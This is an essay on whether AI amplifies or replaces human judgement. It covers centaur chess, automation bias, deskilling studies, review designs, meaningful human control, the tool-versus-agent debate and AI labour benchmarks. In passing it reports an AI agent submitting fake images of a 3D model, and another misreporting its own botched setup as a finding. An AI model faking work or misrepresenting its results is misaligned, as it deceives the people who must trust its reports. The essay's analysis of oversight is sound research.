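Chess shows what can happen to synergy as machines improve over decades. A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which each player had a computer running the chess program of his choice. He called the format "Advanced Chess" and, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), hoped for "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". According to ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*, Veselin Topalov used his program efficiently to defend against Kasparov, then the world champion, and the match ended 3–3.

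In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. They ran four chess programs on three computers and won the final 2½–1½ against a Russian grandmaster, who also had computers and a strong human partner.

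Kasparov credited the winners' skill at directing the computers to look deeply into particular positions, and summed up the formula as "Weak human + machine + better process". One tournament is thin evidence for a formula, especially when a single point decided the final. But *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that people with computers won consistently in the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The programs were already stronger than any person, so in those games people and computers together did better than either alone.

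Shoresh and Loewenstein then tested how long it might last by simulating the partnership. One program, trained only on human games, played like a strong amateur. The other had learned by playing against itself. When they disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games in each test, and its score was the share of points it won.

When two chess players of similar strength were paired, the human-like program scored 0.40 alone and its partner 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the pair scored about 0.50. The pair scored 0.54 with a manager that had never been taught chess and had only learned from results which partner to rely on in which positions. Knowing when to rely on each partner is a different skill from judging moves, which may explain how two amateurs could beat grandmasters.

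The benefit of combining players shrank as the self-taught partner became stronger. Both managers still beat a moderately stronger partner playing alone, but neither beat the much stronger ones. A manager that could look ahead using perfect knowledge of all the players still found useful moves from the weaker one, but no real player has that knowledge.

If an engine chooses the right move in 99 positions out of 100, a person can improve on it only in the remaining one. They have to recognise that position and know the better move, and a single mistaken correction elsewhere cancels the benefit. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention at this stage an "asymmetric error channel" because it can do harm in many more positions than it can help.

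People can still contribute before the game by choosing and configuring engines and deciding which positions deserve long analysis. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite research on tournaments showing that once players could use strong engines, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well and skill in setting up and managing the engines began to matter.

Even this contribution has become hard to measure. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines, large winning margins were once normal. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that its author won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when engines were still too weak to matter much. In Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, players on a computer-chess forum now blame engines for an exceptionally high rate of draws. One describes a trial tournament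 with preset openings and expects that every game would be drawn without them. Forum posts are weak evidence for the exact rate, but if two well-equipped players nearly always draw, we cannot tell from the results which of them managed the engines better.

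## Does the person go on judging, or only approve?

When machines do most of a task better than people, as in chess, people are left mainly with checking the machine's work. Even if a system shows the source passage beside every row and has a button for rejecting the row, the investigator may accept all 3,000 rows without reading them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why this is likely. Automation leaves people with the cases its designers could not work out how to automate. For the investigator, that might be the handwritten note that could record a loan, a gift or a payment.

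These cases take the most skill, but automation removes the practice that maintains it. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and can't easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of their own correction. Understanding of the process fades too, because people develop it by acting on what they know and seeing whether it works. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

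Automation also gives people the job of monitoring. Even highly motivated people stop watching effectively after about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log does not solve this, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. The clinicians who overruled a stronger AI were in this position, and they were wrong more often than right.

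Bainbridge was writing about factories and cockpits, where an operator may have only seconds to act. An investigator can put a doubtful row aside until the next day, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. But extra time does not make up for lost practice or relieve the tedium of checking rows that are nearly always right.

### Accepting wrong advice

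Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. The investigator makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong row, and an error of omission by overlooking a payment because the program did not flag it.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a task much like the investigator's. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong corrected less and accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it, and bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. The participants were online workers with no stake in the figures, so an investigator who has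 to defend the table in court might well be more careful. But on many review screens, too, correcting a row takes more work than accepting it, with several clicks instead of one.

Other experiments show how much wrong advice can harm people's work. Margondai and colleagues cite one in which researchers gave business consultants a task chosen to lie just beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than consultants without it. On tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants with AI finished 12% more work and were 25% faster.

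Margondai and colleagues also describe radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and between 20% and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Experience reduced the suggestions' influence but did not remove it. The gap between these figures includes both the help from good suggestions and the harm from bad ones, so it overstates the harm alone.

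*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate among pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it made them larger.

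Some judgements have no correct answer to check against. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people did subjective labelling tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made them no faster, but they felt more confident and chose the model's labels more often. When the researchers then used the labels to grade the model, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 in some categories. A company that measures its program against a table its reviewers have approved could get a similarly inflated score.

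### Losing a skill, or never learning it

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often experienced doctors found growths without AI before and after they began working with it. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and the date of the examination determined whether it was used. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

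Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues add that the number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less often than before the AI was introduced. This suggests that busier clinics or different patients explain at least part of the drop.

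The doctors may also have kept their skill but used it less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which covers 4,712 patients at one centre over three years, reports no decline in detection without AI. That study was observational too, so the question remains open.

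Longer exposure to automation has produced clearer losses of skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. According to Margondai and colleagues, airline pilots who relied on automation largely kept their hand-flying skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to decline.

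Beginners have no existing skill to fall back on. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. About half the participants could ask GPT-5 for answers while they practised. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

| Task | Solved after practising with AI | Solved after practising without AI |
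|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that cutoff by copying answers. The second trial instead screened people with a test before practice, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In the first and third trials, people who had used AI also skipped significantly more problems. Practice lasted only about ten minutes and the final problems followed immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a day. Suddenly losing a tool may also annoy people enough that they give up.

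Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. The half with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors. The study was small, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and everyone was told to work as fast as possible, which discourages learning.

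Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that records of AI use cannot show whether such losses occur across a population, because they don't measure what people can do without AI.

### Does it matter which part people hand over?

An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, argues that handing over routine work frees people for harder thinking, but handing over evaluation weakens their ability to evaluate, which is what makes the machine useful to them. An draws on informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and offers it as a source of hypotheses, not a test.

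Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings give it some support. They sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
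| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who relied on the AI to check their code learned least and were also the slowest. The two who had the AI write the code but worked to understand it scored highest. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who learned more may have been more interested to begin with. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second trial. People who asked mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without AI.

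Liu and colleagues summarise better evidence, a randomised study of high-school students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025). Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, and a version designed to guide them partly prevented the harm. Research on older tools also supports the first half of An's argument. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills.

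But the line between routine work and evaluation is hard to draw. Working out fractions is routine, yet people still lost some ability when they handed it over. Bainbridge's point about practice suggests that this is because people learn to judge by doing ordinary cases. An investigator who has entered 500 invoices by hand knows what a normal one looks like, and so may notice a strange one. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that handing over routine work is safer for people who have already learned to do it. Even they may need to keep practising, since the accountants' experience suggests they can forget a lot if they don't.

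### Making people check

One remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs, one that delayed the AI's recommendation and one that showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation at once. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

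Answering first also uses up the time the machine was meant to save. If the investigator writes each of 3,000 rows by hand in four minutes and then spends a minute comparing it with the program's, the job takes 250 hours, compared with 200 for working by hand alone and 50 for checking alone. The method makes more sense for a few important judgements, such as whether a payment was a bribe.

Answering first also does not teach people when to change their minds. The pathology experts answered first, and when the AI's advice moved them across the threshold that mattered, it changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies also answered first, and many then stuck to wrong answers.

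Another remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Suppose the investigator's software hides 20 wrong rows among the 3,000 and the investigator catches 16, or 80%. If the investigator also caught 240 real errors, there were probably about 300 in total, so about 60 remain. With only 20 planted errors the estimate is rough, and the number remaining could plausibly be from 15 to 190. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Checking the planted rows takes 20 minutes, and the software can remove them afterwards.

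Margondai and colleagues recommend planted errors but cite no trial of them. Indirect evidence suggests that planted errors would keep people alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted might reduce this loss of trust, though they might then treat real errors as part of the test.

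A third option is to review a random sample closely. Re-reading the documents behind 300 of the 3,000 approved rows, at four minutes a row, would take 20 hours. If none of the 300 is wrong, the investigator can be 95% confident that the table has fewer than about 30 errors, or 1% of its rows. If six are wrong, the table probably has about 60 errors, of which the investigator has found only six. Close review of a sample therefore measures how good the checking was but corrects few of the errors, unless a bad result leads the investigator to check everything again.

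Software can also limit how fast people approve rows. A minimum of 30 seconds a row would add up to 25 hours for the whole table, but the investigator could wait out the time without checking anything. The pathology result suggests that removing time pressure would make mistakes smaller but not rarer. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests it would be better to make approving a row take as much work as correcting it, for example by having the investigator highlight the amount in the source passage before accepting it. An proposes that such obstacles should increase with the stakes, since few people would put up with them on every row.

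None of these checks preserves the skill of working without the machine. Bainbridge suggested maintaining it by letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The Polish doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if their decline was real, regular practice did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that there is no established solution.

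### Meaningful human control

In 2018, in work prompted partly by autonomous weapons, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out a stricter standard, with two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them (tracking). It must also be possible to trace its results to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it (tracing).

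If the investigator decides that repaid loans should not count as payments, tracking requires the table to leave them out. Tracking fails if the program keeps listing them because it has learned to look for any transfer of money. Tracing fails if the investigator signs off on the table without knowing that the program often misses cash payments, even if they clicked "approve" 3,000 times.

A system can meet the standard without a person approving every output. The person who understands the system may be its designer, so an airbag can meet the standard even though nobody decides when it inflates. Meaningful control differs from amplification, because a fully automatic program could satisfy both conditions without helping anyone understand the payments.

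Laws often require less than this. Ben Green examined 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He argued that such rules can make flawed systems look legitimate and give a false sense of security. Other writers have since applied his argument to the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of some systems. Margondai and colleagues want regulators to set performance standards instead, such as how many errors the overseers catch and whether they keep their own skills. Planting errors could show how many the overseers catch, but it would test only whether the rows are right, not whether the investigator asked the program for the right columns.

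## Is amplification a lasting alternative to automation or a stage before it?

Planted errors, second readings and other ways of keeping an investigator alert take time, and they are worthwhile only while the investigator's review removes more errors than it adds. If the investigator reviews 3,000 rows, catches 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 1% of the right ones, perhaps by misreading a passage, the value of the review depends on how accurate the program already was.

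| Rows the program got right | Wrong rows before review | Wrong rows caught | Right rows spoiled | Wrong rows after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 180 | 27 | 147 |
| 98% | 60 | 36 | 29 | 53 |
| 99% | 30 | 18 | 30 | 42 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 2 | 30 | 31 |

Review does more harm than good once the program is right more than 98.4% of the time (0.6 / 0.61). A more careful investigator, who introduced an error into only one correct row in 1,000, would be useful until the program was right 99.8% of the time.

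The simplest reason to think amplification is a passing stage is that machines may improve until a human partner adds nothing to their results. Chess engines have already reached that point in most positions, and Licklider expected machines to dominate thinking eventually. Competition could end the partnership sooner if a machine working alone is slightly worse than the pair but much faster or cheaper.

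### Tool AI and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that even very powerful AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to follow it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool in his sense calculates which action would best serve some aim and summarises the result for a person, while an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the two steps, and that general AI in tool form would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". If so, people could keep making the decisions however good the calculations became.

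The summary is a weak point because it could leave out a drawback or make a bad plan sound attractive. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a comment on Karnofsky's essay, discusses an example in which a program that has to get rid of a disease tells the patient to expect a terrible death. The patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The commenter replies that a tool would keep the search for an answer separate from the choice of how to present it, so it would not pick words for their effect. But the commenter admits that the more exactly they define a tool, the less confident they are that nearly all powerful AI will be one.

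Even a tool that gives truthful advice might recommend that people stop using it only for advice. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes someone asking a tool for the best plan within their resources. The program is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person can refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

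Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the best-known reply to Karnofsky, makes a commercial argument and a technical one. The commercial argument is that people want results more than advice, as a driver wants directions only in order to reach the destination. A person who approves each step also slows the process down. By Amdahl's law, if one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole at most 1/h times as fast. A person who causes half the delay in a trading system therefore limits it to twice its current speed.

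Gwern also argues on technical grounds that agents will be more intelligent, because a program that can act can choose which data to collect and how long to work on each problem. For example, a medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial does. There is also a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose only to give advice and can sometimes do better by acting. Brooks similarly argued that a person with a machine need never do worse than the machine. Both arguments have the same gap, which in Gwern's case is that the agent has to know when acting won't help. Gwern accepts that it needs enough data to learn this.

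### What the reply assumes about speed, cost and learning

The speed argument depends on how long the machine takes. If a program proposes a payment in two seconds and the investigator checks it in a minute, dropping the check makes the work 31 times as fast. But the most capable models can be slow. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes a task, a pace that would suit overnight work on legal documents (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). If a person then spent five minutes checking each result, dropping the check would shorten the job by only 10%. Faster models would raise that figure, and Anthropic already sells a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

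Those tests cost $26.54 a task. A five-minute check by a reviewer paid $60 an hour adds $5. If one result in 20 would cause $1,000 of damage and the reviewer catches half of these, the check saves an average of $25 a task. It costs more than it saves if fewer than one result in 100 would cause that much damage.

High-frequency trading is Gwern's best case for automation because the decisions take a fraction of a second, but it also shows the danger of removing people. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour. Gwern was not surprised, since no firm of that kind could involve many people in its trading decisions and stay profitable. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

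The argument about learning supports less than Gwern claims. Most of the essay's examples are choices a program makes inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine or which example to learn from next. A program can make these choices without taking any decision away from a person. In continuous active learning, for instance, the program chooses which document the lawyer reads next, and the lawyer still decides whether it is relevant.

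Language models complicate both positions. They acquire much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, which supports Karnofsky's position. But Gwern later added that GPT-3, trained only in this way, could imitate agents remarkably well. Companies have since turned such models into agents that use computers and carry out long tasks, much as the commercial argument implied they would.

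### How quickly machines are learning to finish the work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures how much paid work AI agents can fully automate. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, worth more than $140,000 in total. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and people compare its work with a professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects judged acceptable.

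| Date | Best agent's automation rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 13 months the best agent went from failing nearly every project to completing about 99 of the 240. Mowshowitz singled out this result in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) because the model's gains on some other benchmarks were small.

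Part of the July increase came from a better setup around the model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the update, reports that a second agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it passed or the budget ran out. The best model also had a budget of $150 a project, against $50 for the others. Amplification usually leaves checking to people, so it matters that a machine could do some of it.

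But the Center for AI Safety also found that AI judges could not replace people in deciding which projects passed. The AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's work nearly threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

The index doesn't measure what a freelancer could do with an agent's help. A rejected project might need an hour's repair or a complete restart. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) looked more closely at unfinished work by giving AI models tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and marking the results as they would an employee's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer,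 then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. The results leave out a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over other tasks too as models reach the required standard. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met that standard.

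If amplification is a passing stage, a person and a machine in an organisation would share each task for a while before the machine took it over. The shared period may be short. Margondai and colleagues find that on well-defined tasks AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. Human work is expected to shift towards specifying and checking, but so far they have found little sign of it in labour-market data.

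An expects people to keep working with AI, using it for harder tasks as it takes over routine ones. In this view, the most valuable tasks "always sit where human expertise determines outcomes". That has often been true, but nothing guarantees it. In chess, people had no harder part of the game to move on to, only preparation and managing the engines.

### Is the direction of technology a choice?

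Several economists think that companies and governments are choosing too much automation. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued this in "The Turing Trap" (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person. In his account, workers lose bargaining power when machines imitate them. People with less economic power tend to have less political power, so the workers also become less able to change course, which is the trap. If machines instead help people do new things, employers still need those people, who can then insist on a share of the gains.

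Brynjolfsson also argues that machines create less value by imitating human work than by extending it. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had built robots that could do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pots, but no vaccines or aircraft. This is an argument only against machines that copy existing jobs, because the example would support automation if the robots could also have invented vaccines.

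Taxes are one reason to think the market leans towards automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. A company might therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no more productive. In "Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?" (2023), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labour and capital more equally and spending more public research money on technology that complements workers. They wanted AI that would let people such as nurses and electricians do more expert work.

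Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. New kinds of work have thus replaced much of the work that machines took over, but this requires people to be better than machines at the new tasks, at least at first. If machines learned each new task as quickly as people did, new work would no longer replace the work lost.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb objected in 2023 that the same technology often automates some people's work and amplifies other people's abilities. Navigation software automated the route-finding skill of experienced taxi drivers, and so allowed millions of other people to drive for a living. A government that discouraged the automation of expert skills might have kept those people out of the trade.

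It can also be hard to tell whether one is building a tool for amplification or for automation. An cites a study in which AI suggestions raised the productivity of 5,179 customer-service workers by 14% on average, and by 34% for the least skilled. But the AI had learned from records of conversations, including those of the best workers, and similar records could help to train a program that answers customers by itself. Gorry and Morton had noticed in 1971 that supporting a manager's decision could reveal the rules for automating it.

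### Do people assist themselves with AI or delegate to it?

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's Claude models into five patterns. Its first report, in February 2025, used about a million conversations.

| Pattern | Example | Counted as | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Asks for a finished table | Automation | 27.8% |
| Feedback loop | Pastes in error messages until a script runs | Automation | 14.8% |
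| Task iteration | Revises the table with Claude, step by step | Augmentation | 31.3% |
| Learning | Asks how companies disguise bribes | Augmentation | 23.3% |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check a table | Augmentation | 2.8% |

Augmentation therefore made up about 57% of conversations and automation 43%. Automation was slightly ahead by August 2025, at 49% to 47%, but augmentation led again in November, by 52% to 45%. Businesses that built Claude into their own software delegated far more. Anthropic analysed their use separately in 2025 and found that about 77% of it was automation.

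A language model classifies each exchange using only the conversation, so an investigator who asks for a finished table and then spends the afternoon checking it against the documents counts as automating, although that is not full automation by the definitions used here. Someone who asks for an explanation and copies it into a report unread counts as augmenting. The feedback loop most closely matches what Licklider feared, since the person mostly carries error messages to the machine. The figures also count conversations, not the amount of work done, so a day's work by an agent could count as much as a two-minute question.

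### Building powerful tools instead of agents

Some researchers want governments to limit agents instead of leaving the choice to users. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in "Keep the Future Human" (2025) that the danger lies in systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems with any two of these, such as a self-driving car that is autonomous and skilled but narrow, or a research assistant that is general and intelligent but does not act by itself. To enforce the limit, he proposed capping computing power at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than autonomy, but a fixed cap would become looser over time as better algorithms got more ability out of the same computing power.

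In the same year, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". It would form theories to explain data and answer questions with explicit probabilities, but have no goals of its own. People could use it for research. They could also use it to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to do harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

Critics doubt that developers can build powerful AI that remains a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their engineers want. This objection is strongest against models trained to complete tasks. Bengio's design tries to avoid the problem by training the system only to explain and predict. But anyone with access to such a system could turn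 it into an agent with a short script that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal and then carries out the answer.

Restricting only the agents also carries a risk. *llms as a planning overhang*, an online post, argues that if useful language-model tools are promoted while agents are banned, people will build agents anyway. By then the tools might be excellent planners, so the first agents would suddenly become very capable. The post suggests instead developing agents sooner and slowing down work on planning tools. That would be reckless if early agents were already dangerous, and the prediction that a ban would fail is an assumption about politics.

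Neither proposal would guarantee amplification even if it worked. Aguirre's rule would allow a narrow program to fill in the payments table with nobody checking it. Bengio's safeguard could block an agent's actions automatically. Both are mainly meant to keep AI under control, and people could control a system without learning anything from it.

### What if machines judged better than people?

If machines improved until overruling them usually made the result worse, in the investigator's work and nearly everywhere else, some reasons for keeping a person involved would disappear and others would remain in a narrower form.

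People would still set the goals. An argues, against those who think future AI may need no guidance, that optimisation still requires values. But people set the goals in full automation too, as when an investigator asks for a finished table, so the argument favours amplification only if people discover what they want by doing some of the work. A better machine might suggest the column for tender dates before the investigator thought of it. It could not settle whether bribery deserves more attention than, say, late payment to small suppliers, because that depends on whose priorities count, not on skill.

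Someone would still have to answer for decisions, but accountability does not always require a person's judgement. A company can be liable for a faulty product that nobody inspected. Making one employee sign off on everything can be worse than having no reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The argument for human judgement is stronger if the people affected are entitled to reasons from someone they can question. An official accused of taking bribes could reasonably demand that a prosecutor understand the evidence, even if a machine's verdicts were right slightly more often.

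Karnofsky's concern about safety would matter more. A machine can score better than people on every test and still have aims they would reject. People would then want to keep control of important actions, but their approval would protect them only if they could check what they approved. They can compare a payment with its source passage even if they could never have found the passage themselves, but a plan for reorganising an economy is much harder to check.

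Whether people could choose a slower or slightly less accurate arrangement would depend on how much they would lose by it. A court might accept a small loss of accuracy to keep a human judge, but a trading firm that waited for human approval would lose to its rivals unless the same rule bound them all. Rules that bind rival countries are harder to make. Gwern expected American drone operators to become rubber stamps and the Pentagon to move towards autonomous weapons, despite its promises, to stay ahead of Russia and China.

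Understanding is valuable whether people or machines judge better, as Carter and Nielsen argued from the example of chess. But if machines judged better, people would no longer have to understand a case before it was decided. A machine could finish the payments table alone and then explain the evidence to the investigator, answering questions until they understood why the company had paid. That would still amplify the investigator's intelligence by Engelbart's standard, if someone was willing to pay for the investigator's time.
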